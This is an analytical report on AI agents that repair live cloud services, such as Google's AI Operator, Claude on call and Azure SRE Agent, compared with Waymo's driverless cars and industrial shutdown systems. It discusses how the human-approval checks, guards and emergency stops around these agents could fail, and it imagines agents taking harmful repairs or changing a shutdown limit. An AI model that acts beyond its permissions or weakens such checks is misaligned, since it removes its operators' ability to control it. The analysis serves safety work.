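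It isn't even clear that there were unusually many outages. The monitoring service Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to November 16, the most in any week for a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends on how many people a failure affects, and one failure at Microsoft affects a great many. Once the public was alarmed, journalists probably paid more attention to smaller failures, such as trouble signing in at Marriott.

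Walker interviewed experts who disagreed about the lesson. Liz Fong-Jones, of the monitoring company Honeycomb, saw the familiar pattern of one overloaded part passing its load to the next, and said the failure had nothing to do with writing or releasing code with AI. David Woods, the engineer Woods' theorem is named after, thought organisations were removing tests and cross-checks to work faster and more cheaply. Microsoft's account supports both of them to some extent, since the failure spread from server to server and began with a test on the wrong hardware.

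### Why these are not cases of direct control

None of the published explanations involves an AI agent changing a live system on its own authority. If the patching theory is right about the NSA, AI may have found the flaws, but finding a flaw doesn't give a model control of the computers that contain it. The outages aren't known cases of mediated control either, because the organisations haven't said that AI wrote the code that failed. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code, but Hochstein found no public details of what caused the company's outage.

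Conventional automation did contribute. Microsoft's traffic controls spread the failure while trying to keep the service running, and Workday's disaster recovery site, which is meant to protect customers' data, made that data inconsistent. Both fit Hochstein's 2017 conjecture that systems meant to improve reliability contribute to many major failures. The standard remedies would also have been unavailable to an AI agent on call at Microsoft. It would have had to recognise this and page someone, or write and release new gateway code during the outage, when a mistake could have disabled the servers that still worked.

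## Companies that let AI repair their live services

Some companies already let AI agents change live systems without approval, at least for small faults. Google has described its arrangement in the most detail, and Anthropic and Microsoft have also published accounts. All three sell AI products, and nobody outside them has checked their figures.

### Google's five autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade Google's agents by how much of an incident still needs an engineer.

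| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Plans repairs with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| L2, partial | Automation | Engineer | Automation | Engineer |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Engineer |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

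Direct control begins at L3, which covers only well-defined situations, such as a local shortage of capacity. At L4, the agent would also handle incidents that no simple playbook covers and keep trying different repairs until the system recovered. Hochstein's scenario assumes an agent with roughly this much freedom.

AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The L3 permission seems recent. In January, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) described a tool that required an engineer to confirm every change. Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's reliability engineers, says in Google's interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE* that he wants a human in the loop for repairs "at this point". He may have spoken before AI Operator gained its L3 permission, or may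 not have been thinking of minor incidents.

### One repair from alert to recovery

Suppose a new release of a photo service starts failing in one data centre. A read-only system intercepts the alert and spends about two minutes collecting logs, recent changes and similar past incidents. AI Operator then investigates several possible causes in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar faults. It concludes that the new release is the cause and decides to route traffic away from the data centre.

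AI Operator can't run the drain itself. It has to pick a tool from an approved list and send a request to Actus, the gateway between Google's agents and its live systems. Actus turns the request into a specific plan, then does a dry run and checks for an open incident and conflicting actions. Before any drain, whether by an engineer or an agent, Google's software checks that there is enough spare capacity elsewhere and that the drain wouldn't exceed a global limit.

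The risk assessment also covers current conditions, such as other incidents, releases in progress and the time of day. If the incident is minor and the risk is low, Actus carries out the drain at once. If the risk is high or the live system is behaving abnormally, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of rolling back a program, which is generally safe but may not be while the program is receiving new configuration settings.

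Actus then checks whether the drain succeeded. If the alert still hasn't cleared after a set time, AI Operator plans another repair. If it can't find the cause, it hands over to an engineer and posts its full investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start again. Engineers can also use an emergency control, the "Red Button", to pause every agent's actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

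Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Actus calculates its risk score. They describe the safety boundaries as deterministic but also call Actus an agent. If a language model contributes to the score, it could misread an unusual situation in the same way as the agent it checks.

Google gives each agent its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and grants it permissions only when it needs them. Google can therefore reserve some actions for people and trace every change to the agent that made it. Amazon's Kiro, by contrast, reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it.

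### How an agent earns more autonomy

An agent begins at L2. To reach L3 for a type of incident, it has to choose the same repairs as human experts often enough to be statistically convincing. Google collects the experts' choices during their normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects.

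Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. An agent that proposes a rollback gets no credit unless it names the right program and version. Frequent tests on recent incidents should show fairly quickly whether a new model or a change in the live system has made an agent worse.

The tests are less suited to measuring harm. Exact-match scoring counts a useless restart and a drain that overloads another data centre as equally wrong. Tired engineers may also accept the suggested description without reading it closely, which would put errors into the answer key. As the agents handle more incidents of one type alone, Google will have fewer new human examples for testing them on that type.

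### What Google has measured

Google ran an A/B test comparing incident response with and without AI-generated hypotheses about the cause. The hypotheses cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence for each incident, cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. The 44% figure is weaker evidence because Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say that it came from an A/B test, and Google's product teams probably built the supporting checks for the faults they knew best.

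Both figures measure assistance. An engineer still decided what to do, so they don't show what happens when an agent acts alone.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has "successfully run across thousands of incidents", but not how many of these it resolved, how many it handled without approval, or how often it did harm. They show one run in which it misdiagnosed the fault and failed to repair it. A language model then criticised AI Operator's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

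Google stores a record of every run, so it could presumably calculate how often AI Operator's actions cause harm. But by the 3/n rule, even 3,000 autonomous repairs without harm would show only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are harmful, and only for minor incidents. A better test would randomly assign minor incidents to AI Operator or an engineer, then compare repair times and damage. Google has the scale to do this but hasn't published such a comparison.

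### Claude as first responder at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how the company has put its model Claude on call for the systems that build and test its code. A failure in those systems delays engineers but doesn't usually cut off customers, so a mistake there does less harm than it would in most of Google's services.

Claude reads the alerts and follows written instructions to decide which ones justify waking someone. It then sends several agents to examine logs, measurements and recent changes, and posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. People usually make the repair. For example, when about 44 tests on a new service stopped running, Claude traced the problem to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning. Malhotra asked a colleague to turn it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that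 the error rate was back to normal.

A separate agent does have direct control over the gradual release of new features. It watches for problems and automatically turns each feature up or down. Malhotra gave this agent his own permissions, which Google's rules would forbid. Turning a feature down is normally easy to reverse, but his permissions presumably cover much more than that. The version Anthropic offers other companies is read-only.

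An agent that can't change anything can still prolong an outage by deciding that an alert can wait until morning. Claude also writes down lessons after each incident and reads them before the next investigation, so a wrong lesson could mislead it repeatedly until someone notices. Malhotra acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time, but he doesn't report how often it gets the cause wrong or fails to wake someone when it should.

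Palcuie (2026), another Anthropic engineer, is more cautious. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs but says it still confuses correlation with causation. According to a daily.dev summary of his talk, Claude once mistook a broken cache, a store of results that saves repeated computation, for a shortage of capacity. An agent allowed to act on that diagnosis might have added servers, which could have relieved the symptoms without fixing the cache.

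### Azure SRE Agent and its competitors

Customers can give Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent much broader powers than Google gives AI Operator. Microsoft says its agent can run any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, while AI Operator has to choose from a list. In Autonomous mode, Microsoft's agent can use whatever permissions the customer has granted without asking. Even in Review mode, Microsoft requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails, for instance, unless the customer adds a rule against it.

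Customers can restrict the agent further. Microsoft offers a read-only permission level, and administrators can forbid particular tools or write hooks, which are checks that run at set points in the agent's work. But according to Microsoft, a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global ban. The override goes into a log, but by then the agent may already have made the change.

Microsoft's published results are impressive but hard to interpret. In April, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reported that the agent had handled over 35,000 internal incidents autonomously in nine months and saved over 50,000 hours of work. In August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) put the total at more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. Fifty percent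 would be 750,000 incidents, more than 20 times the April figure. Use of the agent grew between the two reports, but Microsoft may also have changed what it counts, and "up to" may refer to the best results rather than the average.

AbdulAziz also reports that the Azure App Service team cut its time to mitigate from an average of 40.5 hours, with people alone, to 3 minutes. A drop this large suggests that much of the original time was spent waiting. He doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of incident, and if they don't, part of the improvement could come from that difference. Suppose engineers handle 100 incidents, 80 taking one hour each and 20 taking 100 hours each, for an average of 20.8 hours. If an agent then took over the 80 short ones and also needed an hour for each, its average would be 95% lower, although no incident would end any sooner.

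None of these Microsoft figures measures how often the agent made an incident worse. The August post promotes a 30-day trial of the agent, so Microsoft had little reason to include failures.

AWS reported a smaller improvement at Amazon's advertising business, where nine teams resolved incidents 33% faster with the AWS operations agent, while the number of incidents stayed about the same. The agent investigated causes, and the teams had only begun to experiment with agents that fix faults autonomously.

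Smaller vendors promise more. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that NeuBird AI has launched a product that puts an agent in charge of coordinating the response to an incident. Its president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says the product can find, build and release a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's approvals. No person can review a patch that quickly, so either the approval is automatic or the figure excludes the wait for it. The article accompanied sponsored event coverage and gives no failure rate.

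### Google's checks and Hochstein's scenario

Google's design is the best documented of these, so it is the fairest test of Hochstein's worry. The table shows which premise of the failure-mode argument each check weakens.

| Google's check | Premise it weakens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of tools | The controller is hard to predict | The agent uses an ordinary tool at a bad moment |
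| Separate identity, temporary permissions | The controller may change the live system | A repair still needs some permissions |
| Dry run, capacity and conflict checks | The controller may change the live system | The checks use wrong data or miss an interaction |
| Human approval when risk is high | The controller may change the live system | The risk score is too low, or the engineer approves a bad plan |
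| Handover to an engineer | The controller acts instead of stopping | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Red Button | People arrive late to a harder problem | Someone has to notice the problem first |

None of these checks completely removes a premise, and none prevents unforeseen states. Human approval comes closest, because an agent at L2 can't change anything by itself. But an engineer can still approve the wrong repair. In a simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the agent recommended a restart, the engineer thought the plan looked solid and approved it, and the restart failed. The failed restart did no harm, and the agent then found the faulty configuration in under two minutes.

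Google's best protection is probably that it limits L3 to minor incidents. The agent is supposed to leave the complex incident in Hochstein's scenario to engineers. However, an incident that looks minor at first can turn out to be more serious. Amazon's 2017 storage outage, for example, began with a slow billing system. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Google classifies an incident as minor, or whether it reassesses the incident after a repair fails.

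Repeated repair attempts are the other weak point. Google requires limits on runaway loops, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give a maximum number of repairs. In an earlier post, summarised on daily.dev, Hochstein argued that a single agent tends to fixate on one explanation, so its second investigation may repeat the first one's mistake. A limit on failed repairs would help here too. For example, Actus could lower an incident to L2 after the first failed repair, though agents would then resolve slightly fewer incidents alone.

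### Interacting repairs and wrong data

The conflict check should catch two agents that try to drain neighbouring data centres at the same moment, like the simultaneous requests in the server-group example. Different actions that are safe alone but unsafe together are harder to catch. Suppose AI Operator rolls a program back to Monday's version while another system is distributing a setting that only Tuesday's version can read. The older program starts, fails to read the setting and crashes. Actus can prevent this only if it has information about both changes and the dependency between them. It may not detect a change that another system or an engineer makes without going through it.

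Wrong data can make the agent and the guard fail together. If the capacity reading for a data centre is too high, AI Operator may choose to move traffic there, the dry run may predict success, and the capacity check may pass, because all three rely on the same reading. An independent measurement, such as actual response times in the receiving data centre, would help more than another calculation from that reading. Moving a small share of the traffic first would also expose the mistake before it affected everyone.

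The same problem applies after a repair. An alert may clear because the repair worked or because the monitoring program has stopped receiving data. In the second case, AI Operator would stop working while users were still affected, unless it also checked that fresh measurements were arriving.

The Red Button has drawbacks. Pausing a release halfway could leave some servers on the old version and others on the new one. The button also has to work during the outage it is meant for. At AWS in October 2025, engineers had to restore internal tools before they could repair the original fault. A companion post to the paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues requires backup options for agents and continuity plans that cover AI failures, but it describes neither.

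Switching the agents off also sends their work back to people. Suppose agents resolve 190 of 200 minor incidents a day and engineers handle the other ten. If engineers withdraw L3 permission during a major outage, the agents can still propose repairs, but someone has to approve all 190. If engineers block the agents completely, they face 20 times their usual number of incidents on top of the outage.

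### Whether manual skills are worth keeping

That workload is harder to manage if engineers have lost practice. Bainbridge warned that people who no longer run a system lose the skills they need when they have to take over from the automation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve "unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive", and that engineers should instead design the guards, prepare the test data and oversee the agents.

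Google is right about some skills. For example, no one needs to practise editing AWS's address records by hand, because there are far too many to edit that way. The time would be better spent improving the software that edits them.

Diagnosis is different, because Google's own design relies on engineers to judge risky repairs at L2, confirm what fixed each incident for the test data, and take over when AI Operator can't find the cause. They need to recognise a wrong explanation under time pressure, and designing guards doesn't give them much practice at that. Malhotra's experience at Anthropic also suggests that engineers need practice at diagnosis. He built Claude's 617-line guide to one type of bug by working through an incident with Claude, and the guide records the steps he takes in a typical investigation. An engineer who had only ever read Claude's reports would find it much harder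 to write or correct such a guide.

Matt Siegler, who interviewed Zelesko, worried that the AI would hand control to someone with no experience of the situation. Zelesko agreed that engineers should keep their knowledge of the live systems, though perhaps "abstracted up a few levels", and suggested that AI could teach them. This would help engineers understand how a system is built, but would help less with diagnosis unless the teaching included practice on realistic faults. According to the summary on daily.dev, Palcuie also worries that engineers' skills will fade and wants companies to keep training them.

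Zelesko also expects Google's engineers to be on call much less. The company now often pairs teams in distant locations so that someone is always awake to respond, and he sees a chance to organise teams differently. If Google reduces this cover because agents usually fix the problems, fewer people will be available when it has to press the Red Button, and they will have had less recent practice.

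Regular drills could preserve much of engineers' repair skills without making users wait for a person during real incidents. Every few months, a company could inject a fault into a test system, switch off the agents and time its engineers. It could also start some drills after an agent's failed repair, which Hochstein expects engineers to find hardest. Rising repair times would be a reason to keep more engineers on call or give them more practice before letting agents handle more incidents alone.

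## AI control of vehicles and industrial plants

Google, Anthropic and Microsoft haven't published how often their agents make an incident worse, but better data exists for driverless taxis. US regulators require companies to report the taxis' crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Waymo's software directly controls a critical system, because it steers and brakes without a person approving each action, and a mistake can kill someone.

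### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed paper on the company's list of its safety studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

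Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its rates imply 183 crashes with a reported injury, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates imply three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it.

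The table gives the eight largest categories of injury crash, ranked by the number expected from human drivers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
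| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–99%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Waymo's cars have almost 50% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected from human drivers. The reduction is even larger for other injury crashes, so rear-end collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers.

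The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, on the same types of road. Waymo's researchers also weight these rates by neighbourhood to match where Waymo drives. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs. The fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

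Many people don't report crashes to the police, so the researchers assume that the records miss 32% of injury crashes and raise the human figure to match. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crashes would still be 74% lower.

The age of Waymo's cars also explains little of their safety advantage over human drivers. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. However, the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo knows of no public data for the same comparison with taxi drivers. An AI agent on call would replace trained engineers, so it would have to meet a higher standard than the average driver.

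The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo had 4% more crashes, though the sample was small.

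Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. Those companies report crashes but not driverless miles, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates, and a company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage.

### What the miles can't show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Traffic crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, even a record of no deaths in 271.3 million miles would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, which is close to the national average.

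The death rate is still likely to be lower, since fatal crashes are mostly of the same kinds as those that cause serious injuries. But a fault that rarely appears and usually kills could easily be absent from these figures.

The confidence intervals also assume that crashes happen independently. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so one flaw could cause many crashes in a day. The intervals are therefore useful for estimating the risk of ordinary crashes, but they are a poor guide to the rare, large failures that the failure-mode argument is about.

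### Faults that thousands of cars share

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. An older feature made the car move on if it seemed to be blocking a bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars with the new software stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still out. The older feature had not caused this before, so the failure is a clear case of what Perrow called interactive complexity. The flawed software was on 3,067 vehicles.

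Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case on September 22. Engineers identified the fault in October, and all the cars had a fix by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Another fault seems closer to the premise that a controller acts when it should stop. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo had no final software fix when it filed the report, but it could limit where and when the software drove.

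Closed freeway lanes have been harder for Waymo to handle. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25.

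The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to the public (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. A second recall on the same day covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to.

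Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But its engineers knew of the fault, made a correction and wrongly judged the cars ready to return. The favourable crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the fault and is weak evidence about safety on other kinds of road, even for the same cars.

These faults would have to become far more harmful to cancel the benefit. Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A single fault would cancel that reduction if it caused serious crashes in 55 cars, about one in 82 of the current fleet, before the company intervened. Nothing close to this has happened, but a few years of driving is too short a record to rule it out.

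### When stopping causes the trouble

A driverless car that can't continue safely is supposed to stop and can ask a remote worker for help. Tane wants the same behaviour from an on-call agent. It works well for a single car but badly when hundreds stop at once.

In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, pointed out that some were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

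A rough calculation shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every five hours, and each request takes a worker two minutes to answer. Seven workers can barely keep up. If a blackout makes each car need help every 15 minutes, the company needs more than 130 workers.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests, which reduces the backlog but leaves more decisions to the software.

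On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Some cars stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. China suspended new permits for autonomous driving a few weeks later, Gioino reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026).

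A company that uses on-call agents could face a similar backlog. If 300 agents page an engineer during one large outage, each may be following its escalation rule, but no team can answer them all. The company would need a way to group the pages and decide which to answer first, and should test it with many agents at once.

### What an agent on a cloud system lacks

Waymo's software has one task, choosing a path and a speed, and anyone can recognise a collision as a failure. An on-call agent may be able to run thousands of different commands, and the harm from a bad one may not appear for days.

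Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, and can withdraw them from freeways or flood-prone roads within hours. The operator of an online service can limit an agent to certain faults, as Google does by letting its agent act alone only in minor incidents. But the purpose of a general agent is to handle unusual faults as well.

Stopping usually puts a car in a safer state, despite the trouble in San Francisco and Wuhan. An AI agent repairing an outage can also stop, but the outage continues.

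The project that became Waymo started in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that the company tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before expanding. AI agents have moved much faster. In its manual, Microsoft suggests only two to four weeks of observation before letting its agent act alone on familiar faults.

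Perhaps the most useful difference between Waymo's cars and on-call agents is the data available about them. Waymo's results are credible partly because other researchers can check them against legally required crash reports. Nobody has to report an on-call agent's harmful actions or the total number of actions it took.

### Independent shutdown systems

Engineers at industrial plants have long experience of limiting controllers that might fail. They call the computers and equipment that run physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks, operational technology. A sensor measures, for instance, the level in a tank. A small industrial computer then compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve.

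Many hazardous plants also have a separate shutdown system, a physical version of runtime assurance, with its own sensor, logic and valve. If the level in a tank passes a fixed limit, this system closes the inlet, whatever the main controller is doing.

Suppose the main controller lets the tank get dangerously full once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If an AI controller makes the same mistake once a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years. The shutdown system still prevents 99% of potential overflows, but actual overflows are ten times as frequent, so the quality of the controller still matters.

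Independence matters even more. Return to the original controller, and suppose that 5% of its failures also disable the shutdown system, perhaps because both use one sensor. The yearly chance of an overflow is then

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006

or about once in 170 years instead of once in 1,000. An AI agent with permission to change the shutdown system's settings could create the same weakness. An operator should therefore deny it that permission, however good its reasons for wanting a limit raised might sound.

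Cloud services can rarely stop safely, so they have few equivalents to the safeguards used in vehicles and industrial plants. The idea works better for preventing irreversible losses, since a separate backup protects data in much the same way.

### Advice from nine security agencies

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They included CISA, the lead US agency for protecting infrastructure.

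The agencies set out four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff. They should ask whether a job needs AI, since an established method may do it with less complexity. They should decide who is responsible for the AI and test it, preferably away from the live plant. They should also monitor it and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

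They are firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads an operator. They also warn that its decisions may change over time and that tighter coupling between actions makes cascading failures more likely.

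The statement does not rule out all AI in control rooms. The agencies note that some industrial controllers already run small predictive models, for tasks that include keeping equipment in a known safe state. They describe language models as working mainly in business systems, on data exported from the plant. They advise operators to keep a person involved when AI is in active control. Like Bainbridge, they worry that staff will lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

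The agencies rely on expert judgement. They list ways in which AI could fail but give no failure rates, and their example of assessing a possible use, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. Their evidence was the known behaviour of language models and long experience of securing industrial equipment. Language models have improved a lot since then, which weakens the argument that they invent facts. It weakens the argument about coupling much less, because a more reliable model can still act on a bad sensor reading.

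### A cooling system and a reboot agent

AI has controlled industrial equipment successfully where operators set firm limits. In 2018, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that runs the cooling in some of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discards options whose predictions are too uncertain and picks the settings expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. The data centre's ordinary control software checks these settings against the operators' limits before applying them. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, in which case conventional rules take over.

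DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, but that figure is little evidence about rare failures. The design is reassuring because its limits are set on physical quantities such as temperature, which the sensors measure directly, and because the fallback is a controller that could already do the job.

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental agent from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that defends an industrial network against intruders. The agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an attacker has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one of three supervisory computers, one of two water-tank processes, or all the machines at once. A reset removes the attacker's access but can briefly interrupt the plant.

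The researchers trained the agent, which is not a language model, on traffic from a replica network that they attacked repeatedly over 14 days. This gave them 40,000 measurements of 30 seconds each. A full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would need about 100 million measurements, which would take 95 years to collect from one replica, so they used a simpler model. The best agent performed almost as well as one that could observe everything, but the researchers had given it a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender wouldn't have.

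Traffic counts don't show how full a tank is. If a tank is 95% full and gaining one percentage point a minute, a reset that leaves the inlet open for more than five minutes would make the tank overflow. A guard could refuse resets above a certain level, and an independent shutdown system could close the inlet. The researchers have left operational safety to future work and plan to test the agent on an industrial test system with a partner, so it hasn't yet controlled a real plant.

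### Carnegie on growing dependence

The agencies wrote mainly for operators of individual plants. *Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, looks at what happens when many operators adopt AI together. It argues that electricity, transport and communications increasingly depend on AI for their core work, while AI depends on them for power, water and data connections. It also predicts that AI will displace workers, leaving fewer people able to intervene or return to the old way of working.

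A failure could therefore disable the tool needed to repair it. Suppose a power company uses AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore electricity, and the power cut also disables the data centre. The company would lose the AI during the power cut, just as AWS engineers lost their internal tools when the database service failed. A separate power supply for the data centre would help, and so would a restoration plan that staff have practised without AI.

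Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues propose applying established resilience practices now, while AI is still being installed, because changes will be much more expensive once companies have built their operations around it.

The failure-mode argument draws on a year of research and on experience with earlier digital technologies. The comparison with the internet is a good reason to plan early, but it can't show how often AI will fail or how much harm it will do. Utilities also kept their internet connections because they were useful, and a fair assessment would include those benefits. For a utility deciding today, the argument is strongest when applied to choices that are hard to reverse, such as dismissing the last operators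 who can run the plant by hand.
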